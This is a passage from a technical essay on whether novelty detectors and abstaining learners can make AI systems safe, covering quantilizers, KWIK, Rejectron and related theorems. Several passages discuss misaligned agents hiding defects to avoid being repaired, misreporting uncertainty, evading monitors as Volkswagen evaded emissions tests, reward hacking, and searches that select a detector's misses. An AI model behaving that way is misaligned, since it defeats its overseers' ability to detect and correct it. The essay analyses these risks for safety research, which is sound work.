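One objection is that this assumes an agent that wants to cooperate. Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He replies that the method is meant to be part of the training that is supposed to align the agent, not a monitor for catching misaligned agents after deployment. That training may continue while the agent is in use. The aim is an agent that is uncertain about its true objective and therefore has a reason to ask for help.

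The reply works only if training produces this uncertainty before the agent settles on a wrong objective. Otherwise, as Taylor and colleagues describe, if a system knows that its objective is defective and that its programmers would want to repair it, it has an incentive to hide the defect, because a repaired system would no longer pursue the current objective. An agent that has wrongly become confident that the vase does not matter will sincerely report no uncertainty, as the tank network would for a cloudy Soviet tank. The detector then faces no deception, but it still has to find an ambiguity that the agent does not register.

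Training can also create mild opposition by accident. Plaut wants agents to maximize reward while asking for help as rarely as possible. If developers train the agent and its detector together toward that goal, the easiest way to improve may be for the detector to flag fewer situations as unfamiliar. His theorems on learning by asking for help avoid this issue by assuming that the agent can perfectly measure how far a new situation is from its past ones.

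Hendrycks and Mazeika cannot use this defence, because they want a successful detector to act as a watchdog over AI systems and give early warning of rogue ones. They acknowledge that such systems may have incentives to evade monitors, and compare them to Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to reduce emissions only during monitoring. A detector in that role would have to deal with the kind of agent that Plaut's method is not meant to catch.

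### Progress that researchers can measure

Hendrycks and Mazeika also make a practical argument for working on anomaly detection, which they call "a concrete measurable problem". They think good benchmarks make research goals tractable and attract many researchers. Early work matters because, according to a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense that they cite, about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. By the time of a future crisis, detection methods might be simple and reliable enough for regulators to require them.

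Hendrycks and Mazeika describe steady improvement in "nines of reliability". A process that succeeds with probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99% is two. Each additional nine cuts failures by a factor of ten, so a detector that goes from catching 90% of novel inputs to catching 99% misses a tenth as many. They do not expect total reliability, because adversaries, rare events and unknown unknowns make it impossible, but they think each additional nine is still worth having. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses partial progress because it falls short of MIRI's standard of zero mistakes.

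This argument is a weaker answer to the objection that the benchmark measures the wrong thing. The extra nine of reliability is real only if the inputs in use resemble those in the test, and an opponent or an agent's own actions can make them differ. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves warn against a false sense of security. They ask researchers to check whether a gain in a safety metric merely reflects a more capable model, since anomaly detection scores tend to rise with ordinary accuracy. In the 2021 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about attacks limited to tiny changes in an image. They write that simplified problems help drive progress, but that researchers may wish to avoid focusing too heavily on any one of them.

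In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier work for treating the link between the two fields as an informal analogy. They compare formal definitions to match particular causes of shift to particular safety issues. In some pairs, a method for handling the shift also serves the safety goal, and in others each problem reduces to the other. This supports part of the view, since work on shift can be safety work in a precise sense. But each link applies only to its own pair, and many concern matters such as fairness or wider access to AI research. The links therefore don't justify inferring general safety from a higher average score on natural shift.

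### What the view predicts

The weak version predicts that detectors with poor scores on natural shift will also fail against an opponent who can use the same inputs and is looking for misses. This is true almost by definition, so confirming it would add little. The strong version makes a riskier prediction, that detectors with better natural-shift scores will also be harder to defeat with a search aimed at them. In Taori and colleagues' tests, classifiers' robustness to attacks was only weakly related to their accuracy on ordinary photographs. That is a discouraging precedent, though the tests did not involve detectors.

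If natural-shift benchmarks measure progress on failures that nobody foresaw, a method developed on some kinds of novelty should also flag kinds that its developers did not use when developing it. Amodei and colleagues demand consistency across many tasks, which tests this prediction as long as the developers have not tuned the method to each task.

The accident argument can be checked against real incidents. If it is right, a detector with good benchmark scores should usually flag the inputs that led to harm. If many of them look ordinary, as the records of the pneumonia patients with asthma would have, better detection would not have prevented the harm in those cases.

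Plaut's approach predicts that a suitably trained agent will keep asking for help when asking lowers its reward and when nobody is supervising it. A fall in requests is a good sign only if errors in unfamiliar situations also fall. Otherwise, training has taught the agent to stop asking without teaching it what to do.

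## The view that selected inputs are a different problem

If Plaut's training method works, the agent has no reason to get around its own detector. Taylor and colleagues plan for systems whose designers cannot assume this. They set a standard of zero significant mistakes and distrust methods that rely on a system's ignorance. They observe that greater ability can make a system less likely to do what its designers want. For example, a program that learns to play a video game for points may find a glitch that yields enormous scores, and a more capable program is more likely to find one.

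On this view, every useful novelty detector misses some inputs, and a strong enough search will find them. The detector's average miss rate on natural inputs is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform when something is searching for its misses.

### From an average to a search

A useful detector has to accept some inputs it has never seen, and it must learn which ones to accept from a finite sample. Training it on known misses has limited benefit. Taylor and colleagues noted in 2016 that many models still had further adversarial examples after training on many correctly labelled ones.

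A perfect test record doesn't rule out misses. If a detector's true miss rate on some source is p, its chance of catching all n novel inputs from that source is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So a detector that has caught 30,000 novel inputs in a row may still miss 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that each novel candidate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a miss, independently of the others. The chance that n candidates include at least one miss is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. For 1,000 natural candidates this is about 9.5%. For 100,000 candidates in a search it is about 99.995%. A detector ten times as good only delays the outcome:

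| Miss rate | 1,000 candidates | 100,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 99.995% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 63% | 99.995% |

These percentages understate the difference between the two cases. When 1,000 novel inputs arrive naturally, each is a separate occasion, and the detector handles 999.9 of them correctly on average. When a search tries 100,000 candidates to choose one action, the detector removes all the novel candidates except those it misses, so the chosen action may be a miss almost every time.

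The calculation assumes that misses are independent, which is unlikely. If the candidates are all small variations on one design, the detector will tend to flag all of them or none, and 100,000 candidates may be equivalent to only a few hundred independent ones. But a search that adjusts after each flag can find a miss in far fewer attempts than random sampling would. The numbers illustrate the effect of search size and are not a forecast for any real detector.

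It also assumes that the search ends up acting on the miss it finds, which requires the search to continue after a flag. If the first flag stops the search and calls in a person, a miss can occur only if the detector misses the first novel candidate, so the chance of a miss stays at 1 in 10,000 however many candidates the search could have tried. The missed candidate must also score better than the familiar options on the search's criterion. If ordinary screwdrivers were the cheapest kind, a search for cheap screwdrivers would not choose the odd ones that the detector had missed.

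### Why the best-scoring option tends to be strange

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Taylor's co-authors, argues in *Edge instantiation* (2016) that for most goals people might write down, the highest-scoring option lies at an extreme that people would find weird.

Yudkowsky's main example is Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AI systems the goal of making humans smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful system would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Making each smile as small as possible maximizes their number, and the smallest possible smile looks nothing like the photographs the designers had in mind.

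He distinguishes this from mere ambiguity in the instructions. If "smile" covered a wide range of things and the system picked one at random, the designers might occasionally get an unusual example. A system that ranks the possibilities by score will systematically get an extreme one. The same distinction applies to detectors, because a benchmark average measures performance on novel inputs picked at random, while a search picks inputs by ranking them.

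Yudkowsky also expects simple patches to fail. In his version of the sorcerer's apprentice, an agent told to fill a cauldron floods the workshop because its goal gives more credit for more water. Its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds other agents to carry the water. They then stop giving credit for water beyond four buckets, but it still floods the workshop to be surer that the cauldron is full. Each rule removes some options, but the option that scores highest among the rest is still extreme. A novelty detector that blocks whatever it flags is the same kind of rule, though it covers many options that nobody listed.

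A companion article, *Unforeseen maximum*, describes the mistake from the designer's side. The designer sees that the best option they can think of is a good one and concludes that a system pursuing the goal will choose it, but the system chooses from a larger set. At a conference in 2009, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gains in compressing what it observes, which he thought would lead it to do science and make art. Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that it would instead build devices that encrypt long runs of ones and zeros and then reveal the key, since each revelation would make a lot of data compressible at once.

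*Unforeseen maximum* suggests that people miss such options partly because they search for plans that are normal and good. The people who assemble test sets for novelty detectors probably have the same blind spot, since they collect unfamiliar animals, textures and handwriting, all of which somebody had already thought of. It adds that a bad option may come within the system's reach only when the system becomes more capable than it was during development. A detector could then have a perfect record in development and first encounter the hard inputs in use.

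These articles support their claims with thought experiments and with cases of researchers proposing goals that had obvious loopholes. Yudkowsky calls his own claim a hypothesis and says the problem is much less severe for systems that are not advanced. His examples establish that extreme options can rank highest, but not how often a detector would miss them.

In *Optimization Amplifies*, Scott Garrabrant argues more generally that optimisation for any goal, not only by an adversary, drastically disturbs small probabilities and small errors. He thinks a rule that is approximately right almost all the time is good enough when there is little optimisation, but that under strong optimisation people need a mathematician's precision to be even approximately correct.

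People optimise against each other all the time and mostly keep each other in check without proving anything. This is reassuring when the parties have similar ability, but less so when one can consider far more options than the other.

The damage from optimisation also depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. When the tail is long, optimising the measure can work against the goal.

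Suppose a system scores options, and for 9,999 in every 10,000 the score equals the option's true value, which is between 0 and 1. The remaining option scores 2, but its true value is −100. The score is wrong by only about 0.01 on average, and an option picked at random is worth about 0.49 on average. But if we pick the highest-scoring of 100,000 random options, it is almost certain to be worth −100. Now suppose instead that every score is wrong by at most 0.01. The average error is no larger than before, but the highest-scoring option is always within 0.02 of the best one available, however many options we search. A detector's misses may resemble either case, and we can't tell which from an average. If two detectors have the same miss rate, one that misses only mildly unusual inputs is much safer under search than one that occasionally passes something disastrous.

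### Red teams that outdo nature

If natural inputs are a weak test, testers can search for failures themselves. Alignment researchers model this as learning with catastrophes. A catastrophe is an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. During training, a judge can decide whether any record of observations and actions is catastrophic, including invented records. After deployment, there is no time to consult the judge, and a single catastrophe counts as failure.

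The problem would be easy with unlimited computing power. Before each use, the designers would run the agent in every possible environment, add the record of any catastrophe to the training data with a penalty, and repeat until no catastrophes remained. This process would certainly end if the agent were a competent learner, but it needs far too many environments to be practical.

The usual substitute is a red team, a person or program that tries to construct situations in which the agent fails. Before each real episode, the agent plays a fixed number of games against the red team. If the red team wins a game, the agent trains on the failure and the games start again. The hope is that withstanding the red team is a stronger test than any natural situation, because the red team deliberately looks for failures.

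The same procedure could harden a novelty detector, with the red team searching for novel inputs that the detector lets through. The evidence it gives is only as strong as the search. Suppose a system will search 100,000 candidates, and its designers want the chance that it finds any miss to be under 1%. If misses are independent, the miss rate must be under 1 in 10 million, and by the earlier rule testers would need about 30 million candidates without a miss to be reasonably sure of it. A red team that stopped after a few thousand failed attempts could not show that the miss rate is that low.

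Red-team inputs are also harder to judge. In an ordinary benchmark, the tester knows which inputs are novel because they came from a different dataset. A red team invents its inputs, so someone has to decide whether each one is novel and plausible enough to matter. A powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human judge, so the judge would need help from other AI systems. Finally, the model applies only if the agent always has some way to avoid catastrophe. If the environment can produce a disaster whatever the agent does, training will not prevent it.

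### Limiting the selection

The best reply to the search argument is to accept its arithmetic and use a weaker search. Jessica Taylor worked out a version of this in 2015, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. What she calls a quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the options by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, rather than taking the highest-scoring option. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top 1%.

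Picking at random from the top fraction of options limits how much selection can increase any risk that was present in the base distribution. Let B(x) be the probability of option x under the base distribution, and let q be the total probability of the top fraction. Each option in the top fraction is then picked with probability B(x)/q, and every other option with probability zero, so no option is more than 1/q times as likely as it was before.

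Let m be the probability that a random draw from the base distribution is a miss. Adding up over all the misses gives

probability that the quantilizer picks a miss ≤ m/q.

The same calculation applies to any other harm, so a 0.1-quantilizer has at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times, as MIRI reports. These bounds hold even if nobody knows in advance which options are harmful. Quantilizing is also the best policy when no option may become more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, because a system gets the highest expected score by raising the best options to that limit until the probabilities sum to one.

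Suppose again that m is 1 in 10,000. With q = 0.01, the chance of picking a miss is at most 1%. With q = 0.0001, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative. How close the true chance comes to the bound depends on where the misses rank. If they are spread evenly, the chance is 1 in 10,000 for both values of q. If they all rank at the top, as Yudkowsky's argument suggests they would, the chance reaches the bound.

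The pool of options in the earlier example, where 1 in 10,000 scores 2 but is really worth −100, is the second case:

| Fraction q | Chance of picking the bad kind | Average true value of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a random pick) | 0.01% | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 1% | −0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | −100 |

A little selection is better than none here, but a lot is worse. The best setting is about q = 0.14. Designers could not compute this setting without knowing how bad the worst options are, but they could still use the bound to work out how fast the risk could grow.

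In novelty detection, testers can use the bound to estimate how much worse a detector could do on selected inputs than on natural ones. If its miss rate is m on draws from the base distribution, its miss rate after selection is at most m/q. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 1% when q = 0.01, testers need to show a base miss rate of 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 draws without a miss. When q = 0.0001, they need to show 1 in a million, which takes about 3 million draws. Picking the best of n random draws has a similar limit, because the chance of picking a miss is at most nm. With 1,000 draws and a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, that limit is 10%, close to the 9.5% in the first calculation.

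More generally, evidence from one source of inputs applies to another if no input is more than K times as likely under the second as under the first. The miss rate is then at most K times as high. For a quantilizer, K = 1/q. An unrestricted search has no such bound, because every time it runs, it can return an input that would occur naturally once in a billion years.

### What the quantilizer's bound requires

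The bound applies only to the distribution that the testers sampled. A miss rate on photographs of unfamiliar animals is no use for a quantilizer whose base distribution is the actions of a factory manager. *When to use quantilization* adds that the guarantee needs the harm left out of the score to be small on average under the base distribution. The essay suggests we can expect this when the base is human behaviour, because people writing a scoring rule may forget some possible failures but should not leave out mistakes that they often make themselves.

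MIRI notes that even ordinary actions may tend to have very good or very bad results. If so, m is large before any selection. A capable system could in principle predict which actions will have good results, but a quantilizer that selects on a different score may keep the bad actions and drop the good ones that balanced them.

Taylor and colleagues think the main weakness is the choice of base distribution. A random action from the top 1% must be likely to solve the task, while a random action from the whole distribution must be safe. Both requirements are harder to meet together as tasks get harder. If only one in a million ordinary human actions would cure a disease, a quantilizer that reliably finds the cure needs a q of about one in a million, and the bound allows a millionfold increase in risk. So the reply works best for tasks that people could nearly do anyway, and the search argument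 remains strong for the tasks where designers would most want a more capable system.

The bound m/q also depends on where the detector sits. It holds if the quantilizer picks first and the detector then checks the pick, with any flag going to a person. If the quantilizer instead picks only from options the detector has accepted, misses make up a larger share of those options. The difference is small when most base options are familiar, because the detector removes few of them. But when nearly every option is novel, the detector removes nearly all of them and those left are misses, so even a random pick will be a miss.

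Selection also compounds over repeated decisions, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a system makes two choices, each from the top eighth of its options, and harm follows only when both choices come from the top eighth. This happens once in 64 times under the base distribution and every time with two separate quantilizers, so the risk grows 64-fold even though each choice was limited to a factor of eight. Treating the two choices as a single plan and picking from the top eighth of plans would keep the factor at eight. If harms add up from one decision to the next, the original bound still holds, and *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses an assumption of this kind to extend quantilizing to long sequences of decisions with a reasonable amount of computation.

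The assumption that harms add up is strong for a detector, because it allows for single novel inputs but not for a sequence of familiar steps that together produce something nobody has seen. A detector that scores one input at a time would flag none of those steps.

### Whether anything is searching

Another objection to the search argument, which doesn't involve limiting anything, is that an agent may have no reason to look for misses. A delivery robot that compares a few ordinary routes and takes the shortest is not searching for inputs that its detector mishandles, so the 99.995% figure doesn't apply to it. Even an agent that searches hard may, like the maker of cheap screwdrivers, be searching for something unrelated to the detector.

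Part of the answer is that a search needs no intention behind it, because a single optimising stage anywhere in the process is enough. Yudkowsky considers an agent that accepts any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success and doesn't look for a better one. Flooding the workshop and adding four buckets then stopping both meet that standard. If one of the routines that propose plans happens to minimise its own use of disk space, and the flooding plan takes less space to write down, the agent will flood the workshop.

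MIRI discusses a similar worry, that an agent seeking only good-enough results might build a maximising agent because that is an effective way to get them. A quantilizer can avoid this if building such an agent is a rare enough choice under its base distribution.

Yudkowsky's example explains how strange plans can arise by accident, but not why they would get past a detector. Explaining that requires the detector's output to affect what the search tries next, as when a system redesigns whatever is flagged or when training rewards it for fewer flags. The argument is considerably weaker if designers halt the system at the first flag and never train on flags.

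Halting has drawbacks, however, and the people affected may restore the loop themselves. An operator who finds that a job has halted might keep rewording the instructions and rerunning it until a run finishes without a flag. Together, the operator and the agent would then be discarding every plan that the detector flags and keeping the first one that it doesn't, even if neither intends to evade it.

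## The view that safety needs guarantees for any source of inputs

A benchmark score applies only to inputs like those in the benchmark, and the quantilizer's bound covers only the base distribution that testers sampled. Designers who rely on either must know where inputs will come from. This is hard when an operator can start a search for misses just by rerunning a flagged job. Some researchers therefore want abstention rules whose guarantees hold for any source of inputs, so that nobody needs to know whether a shift is natural, self-caused or adversarial.

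These guarantees still need assumptions. Most make strong assumptions about the right answers, even though they assume little about the inputs. They usually assume that the true rule is among those the learner considers, which learning theorists call realizability.

### KWIK as a game

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) presents KWIK as a game between a learner and an environment. Both know a set H of candidate rules. The environment secretly picks one as the true rule, and it may pick whichever makes the learner's task hardest. In each round it shows the learner any input it chooses. The learner either answers or says "I don't know" and then receives the correct label. One wrong answer loses the game, and the learner must also keep the number of times it says "I don't know" below a limit fixed in advance.

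The environment doesn't have to draw its inputs from a distribution, and it can react to everything the learner has done. Li and colleagues wanted this because a learner that explores affects which examples it sees next, and so causes shift itself.

The tank classifier can play this game with three candidate rules. One sorts by type of tank and another by brightness. The third calls a tank Soviet only if it has a Soviet shape and stands in sunshine. All three fit the training photographs, which appear in the first two rows:

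| Picture | Type rule | Brightness rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank, sun | Soviet | Soviet | Soviet |
| American tank, cloud | American | American | American |
| American tank, sun | American | Soviet | American |
| Soviet tank, cloud | Soviet | American | American |

Suppose the type rule is true and the environment shows an American tank in the sun. The rules disagree, so the learner asks, and the label "American" eliminates the brightness rule. The environment then shows a Soviet tank under cloud. The two remaining rules disagree, so the learner asks again, and the label "Soviet" eliminates the combined rule. With one rule left, the learner never needs to ask again. If the environment had started with the cloudy Soviet tank, a single label would have eliminated both wrong rules.

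The learner answers only when all remaining rules agree. The true rule is always among them, because labels never eliminate it, so every answer is right. When the rules disagree, the learner requests a label, which eliminates at least one wrong rule. With a finite set H of deterministic rules, the learner therefore makes at most |H| − 1 requests, whoever chooses the inputs and in whatever order.

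Such a learner does not measure novelty. It would ignore a flock of birds in a picture if every remaining rule gave the same label, and it would ask about a Soviet tank on a cloudy day even if the picture looked ordinary. In theory, it also meets the standard that Taylor and colleagues set for inductive ambiguity identification, since it makes no mistakes and asks only when the data don't determine the answer.

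### When the true rule is missing or the rules are many

Now suppose the army wants captured Soviet tanks that carry an American star to count as American. None of the three rules uses the star. All three classify a captured tank in sunshine as Soviet, and the learner returns this wrong answer without asking.

The learner cannot discover the problem by itself. Because there are only two labels, at least one remaining rule matches the label it receives each time it asks. It eventually has one rule left and stops asking. Li and colleagues require the limit on requests to hold even if the true rule is missing, but they do not require accurate answers in that case.

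*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) concludes that forbidding mistakes makes no sense without realizability, so any extension to that setting, which learning theorists call agnostic, has to weaken the ban on mistakes. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) credits Szita and Szepesvári with extending KWIK to the agnostic case for learners that predict numbers. Its own approach compares the learner with competitors that may abstain regularly but make few mistakes. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) keeps realizability and describes a version of KWIK in which the learner may make up to k mistakes.

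Adding rules until the true one is certain to be included raises the number of requests the learner may need. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one regular customer starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. The learner must predict fights from who is in the bar. With ten customers there are 90 pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner needs at most 89 requests. If it assumes nothing about what causes fights, the outcome for one group gives no information about any other, and it may have to ask about all 1,024 possible groups. Each additional customer doubles the number of groups.

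The number of requests can grow exponentially with the number of features, even when the learner knows the form of the true rule. One example is a rule of the form "yes if all of these features are present". With n yes-or-no features, a learner that is allowed to make mistakes can guess "no" when unsure and learn the rule with at most n + 1 errors. Li and colleagues note that a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) requests for the same rules. With 40 features, that is at most 41 errors compared with on the order of a million requests.

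With infinitely many possible rules, the requests for labels may never end. Suppose the brightness rule has an unknown cut-off between 0.4 and 0.6. The environment can show a picture at 0.5, then one inside whichever half still contains the cut-off, and so on forever, because each label narrows the range but never reduces it to a single value.

Noisy labels also increase the number of examples needed, because one label no longer eliminates a rule for certain. Under Li and colleagues' bound, estimating the chance that a biased coin lands heads to within 0.05, with 99% confidence, takes about 1,060 tosses.

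### Rejecting inputs after seeing the whole batch

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) made such guarantees possible for many infinite classes by letting the learner see all the test inputs before deciding which to reject. The learner first trains a classifier h on n labelled examples from the training distribution P. It then receives n unlabelled test inputs, which can come from any source, and decides which to classify and which to reject.

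The learner needs the unlabelled test inputs because an opponent who finds one mistake can repeat it. A detector that judges inputs one at a time and accepts the mistake once will accept it every time, but in a batch the repeats form a suspicious cluster. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such clusters also appear without an opponent, as when lung scans showing COVID-19 looked normal individually but unusual as a group.

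Learning an interval on a line illustrates how the batch helps. Suppose the true rule labels an input positive if it lies between two unknown numbers a and b. If the training set includes positive examples, every input between the lowest and highest of them must be positive. The only doubtful inputs lie between those two examples and the nearest negative example on each side. The learner rejects inputs in those two gaps and makes no errors on the inputs it labels.

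A training set with no positive examples is harder to handle. Suppose it has 99 negative examples, one at each whole number from 1 to 99 on a scale from 0 to 100. The true interval could lie in any of the 100 gaps they leave. Without test inputs, the only way to rule out errors is to reject every input in the gaps, which means almost every ordinary input.

Suppose a batch of 1,000 test inputs arrives. If they came from the same source as the training data, each gap would hold about ten. The learner rejects any gap that holds more than 30 and predicts "negative" everywhere else. If an opponent puts 200 inputs between 41 and 42, the learner just rejects that gap. The true interval fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most 30 errors, wherever the inputs came from.

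The general algorithm, Rejectron, applies the same idea to other classes of rules. It looks for a rule that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, where ε is a tolerance set in advance. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two disagree, then repeats the search on the remaining inputs until it finds no such rule. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the original batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

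Few errors remain because of realizability. The true rule fits the training data, so it is one of the rules Rejectron can find. If h were wrong on more than ε of the accepted inputs, the true rule would disagree with h on all of those errors, and the algorithm could not have stopped. Rejectron avoids rejecting nearly everything because it tolerates small disagreements, whereas KWIK abstains on any disagreement.

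The exact guarantee depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For intervals d is 2, because no interval can include the outer two of three points without the middle one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner accepts and misclassifies at most 2ε* of the inputs from the test source, and rejects at most ε* of ordinary inputs, where

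ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For intervals with a million labelled examples, a million test inputs and δ = 1%, this gives at most 3.1% errors and 1.5% rejections. Ten times as much data reduces both to about a third. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can achieve a better rate than order √(d/n).

The guarantee doesn't limit how many test inputs the learner rejects, and if they are all novel, it may have to reject all of them. In a companion theorem, the opponent knows the training data, the true rule, the classifier and the algorithm, and can use this knowledge to choose every input in the batch. The theorem therefore covers an adaptive attack on the detector, which makes it a much stronger result than a high score on a fixed benchmark.

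The theorem still limits only the share of errors, however, and a search can select one of those errors. Suppose the screwdriver system submits a million designs as one batch and then builds the cheapest accepted one. The theorem allows tens of thousands of accepted errors, and the cheapest design could be one of them. If the system redesigns rejected objects, the learner has to run again on a new batch that includes the new designs. The theorem is therefore better suited to a content filter that handles every image than to a system that acts on one option out of a million.

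The learner also needs the true rule to stay the same between training and use. This assumption fails for the pneumonia patients with asthma, whose risk would change if doctors treated them differently. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that it holds in several applications but not all. They also prove that in the agnostic case, where the best available rule is wrong on a small share η of inputs, no learner can guarantee errors and rejections below the order of √η. A best rule that is wrong on 1% of inputs can therefore lead to errors and rejections of around 10%.

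Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, improve the rate by assigning a fixed loss to each abstention. Their learner abstains in whatever way minimises its worst possible loss over all rules that fit the training data. Suppose 10% of test inputs come from a region the training data never covered, and an abstention counts a tenth as much as an error. With intervals and a million examples, the expected loss per input is at most 0.0101, where an error counts as 1. Abstaining on the uncovered region accounts for 0.01 of that, so the learner does almost as well as if it had known where the region was.

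Kalai and Kanade call the uncovered region an unknown unknown. In their model, the designers don't know which inputs will be new, but they do know a class of rules that includes one giving the right answers for those inputs. That class may not include such a rule if nobody anticipated the failure.

Much of the later research is on efficient algorithms for the same problem. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) studies agnostic versions with both random and adversarial test inputs. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) trains an ordinary classifier, then filters the test data to decide where the classifier can be trusted.

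### Abstaining in a contaminated stream

Many systems can't wait to collect a batch of inputs before responding. Surbhi Goel and others introduced a model for this case. Clean inputs arrive one at a time from a fixed distribution, and an opponent can insert any number of others. The learner never finds out which inputs were inserted. Mistakes count on every input, but abstentions count only on clean ones, so the learner isn't penalized for abstaining on an inserted input. The labels always follow one rule from a known class.

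Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, prove sharp results for this model. If the learner knows the clean distribution, it can limit mistakes to d ln(1 + T)/ln(4/3) over T inputs while abstaining on at most two clean inputs on average. For d = 2 and a million inputs, the limit is 96 mistakes, even against an opponent that reacts to the learner's behaviour.

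The combined errors are much higher when the clean distribution is unknown. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that they must then grow at least as fast as √T, even for some very simple classes with d = 1. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first method that works for every class of finite VC dimension, with errors growing roughly as T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to √T for a fixed d. For a million inputs, ignoring constants, that is a reduction from about 32,000 errors to about 1,000.

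The improved result applies to an oblivious opponent, which chooses all its inputs before the stream starts. If inputs depend on the system's own behaviour, the guarantee must cover an adaptive opponent, which reacts to each decision. Blanchard and colleagues give guarantees for this case only for some classes, and the bounds contain large extra terms. For linear classifiers with p features, one term is p⁵(ln T)⁵, where T is the length of the stream. Even with two features, this term exceeds 16 million when T is one million, so the bound guarantees nothing.

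The source of the inputs therefore still matters when the clean distribution is unknown, although it affects the size of the guarantee more than whether one exists. The labels are realizable in every case. Blanchard and colleagues' motivating example is a processor that guesses which way a program will branch and loses a little time when it guesses wrong. Counting all mistakes equally suits that example, but not a system whose first mistake could be a disaster.

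### Agents that stop

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to an agent that learns by imitating an expert. The agent has recordings of the expert's actions in a training environment, but its recordings of the same expert in a changed environment show only the situations. For example, a car might learn from a fleet with full sensors and then have to drive in new cities for which only dashcam footage exists.

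The agent follows one policy that fits the training recordings and compares it at each step with a small set of other policies that also fit. It stops at the first disagreement. Goel and colleagues prove that a small set is enough. Suppose K comparison policies and the expert's policy are all drawn at random from the same distribution. By symmetry, the chance that the expert's policy disagrees with the agent's before any comparison policy does is at most 1/(K + 1), so with K = 99 the agent would avoid departing from the expert's policy in at least 99% of cases. A game-theoretic argument extends this result to an expert who is not picked at random.

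The resulting agent rarely stops in the training environment, and in the changed environment it does nearly as well as the expert until it stops. With n recordings from each environment and a finite set Π of deterministic policies, both the stopping rate and the loss relative to the expert are on the order of √(ln |Π|/n), regardless of the task's length, provided its total cost has a fixed limit.

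The guarantee covers only what happens before the agent stops, so it assumes that stopping is safe. The paper's example is a self-driving car that pulls over in a blizzard, but some systems have no safe way to stop. The agent also needs recordings of the expert in the new environment, so someone must already have encountered the novelty.

### Agents that respect precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent designed to avoid disasters its designers could not define or foresee. The agent assigns probabilities to a set of world-models and updates the probabilities as it observes the world. At each step, it selects the most probable models until their probabilities add up to at least β, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. It sometimes defers to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy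 known to be safe.

Let E be any event that has never happened. Their main theorem is that, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w),

the agent never causes E for the first time. Only the mentor can do so. Here w is the probability that the agent initially gives the true world-model, and c is described below. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent respects precedent in this way also approaches 1.

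The proof constructs a model that behaves exactly like the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two, so the constructed model's probability stays at a constant fraction c of the true model's. If β is high enough, the constructed model is always among those the agent considers. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent prefers a different plan or defers to the mentor. The agent doesn't need to be told about E, and the same argument works for any event that the class of models can represent.

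E can depend on the whole history, so it can be a series of familiar steps that together lead somewhere new. A detector that scores one input at a time would miss this. Under the theorem, the agent can still behave differently from its mentor. Suppose the mentor chooses heads or tails with equal probability, and heads gives more reward. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent will favour heads in the long run, however pessimistic it is.

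The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee needs β to be 0.99999999999. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone at first, so that the agent assigns the true model a high probability before taking over. If w rises to a half, β only has to be 0.999995. But c varies between events. If the initial probabilities favour simple models, as they often do in this kind of theory, complicated disasters have a smaller c and need more pessimism.

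The theorem assumes that the true world is in the agent's set of models, that this set includes every model up to some level of computational complexity, and that checking whether E has happened falls within that level. It also assumes that true rewards always exceed some positive minimum. The results on performance and deferring further require the mentor's policy to be in the agent's set of mentor-models.

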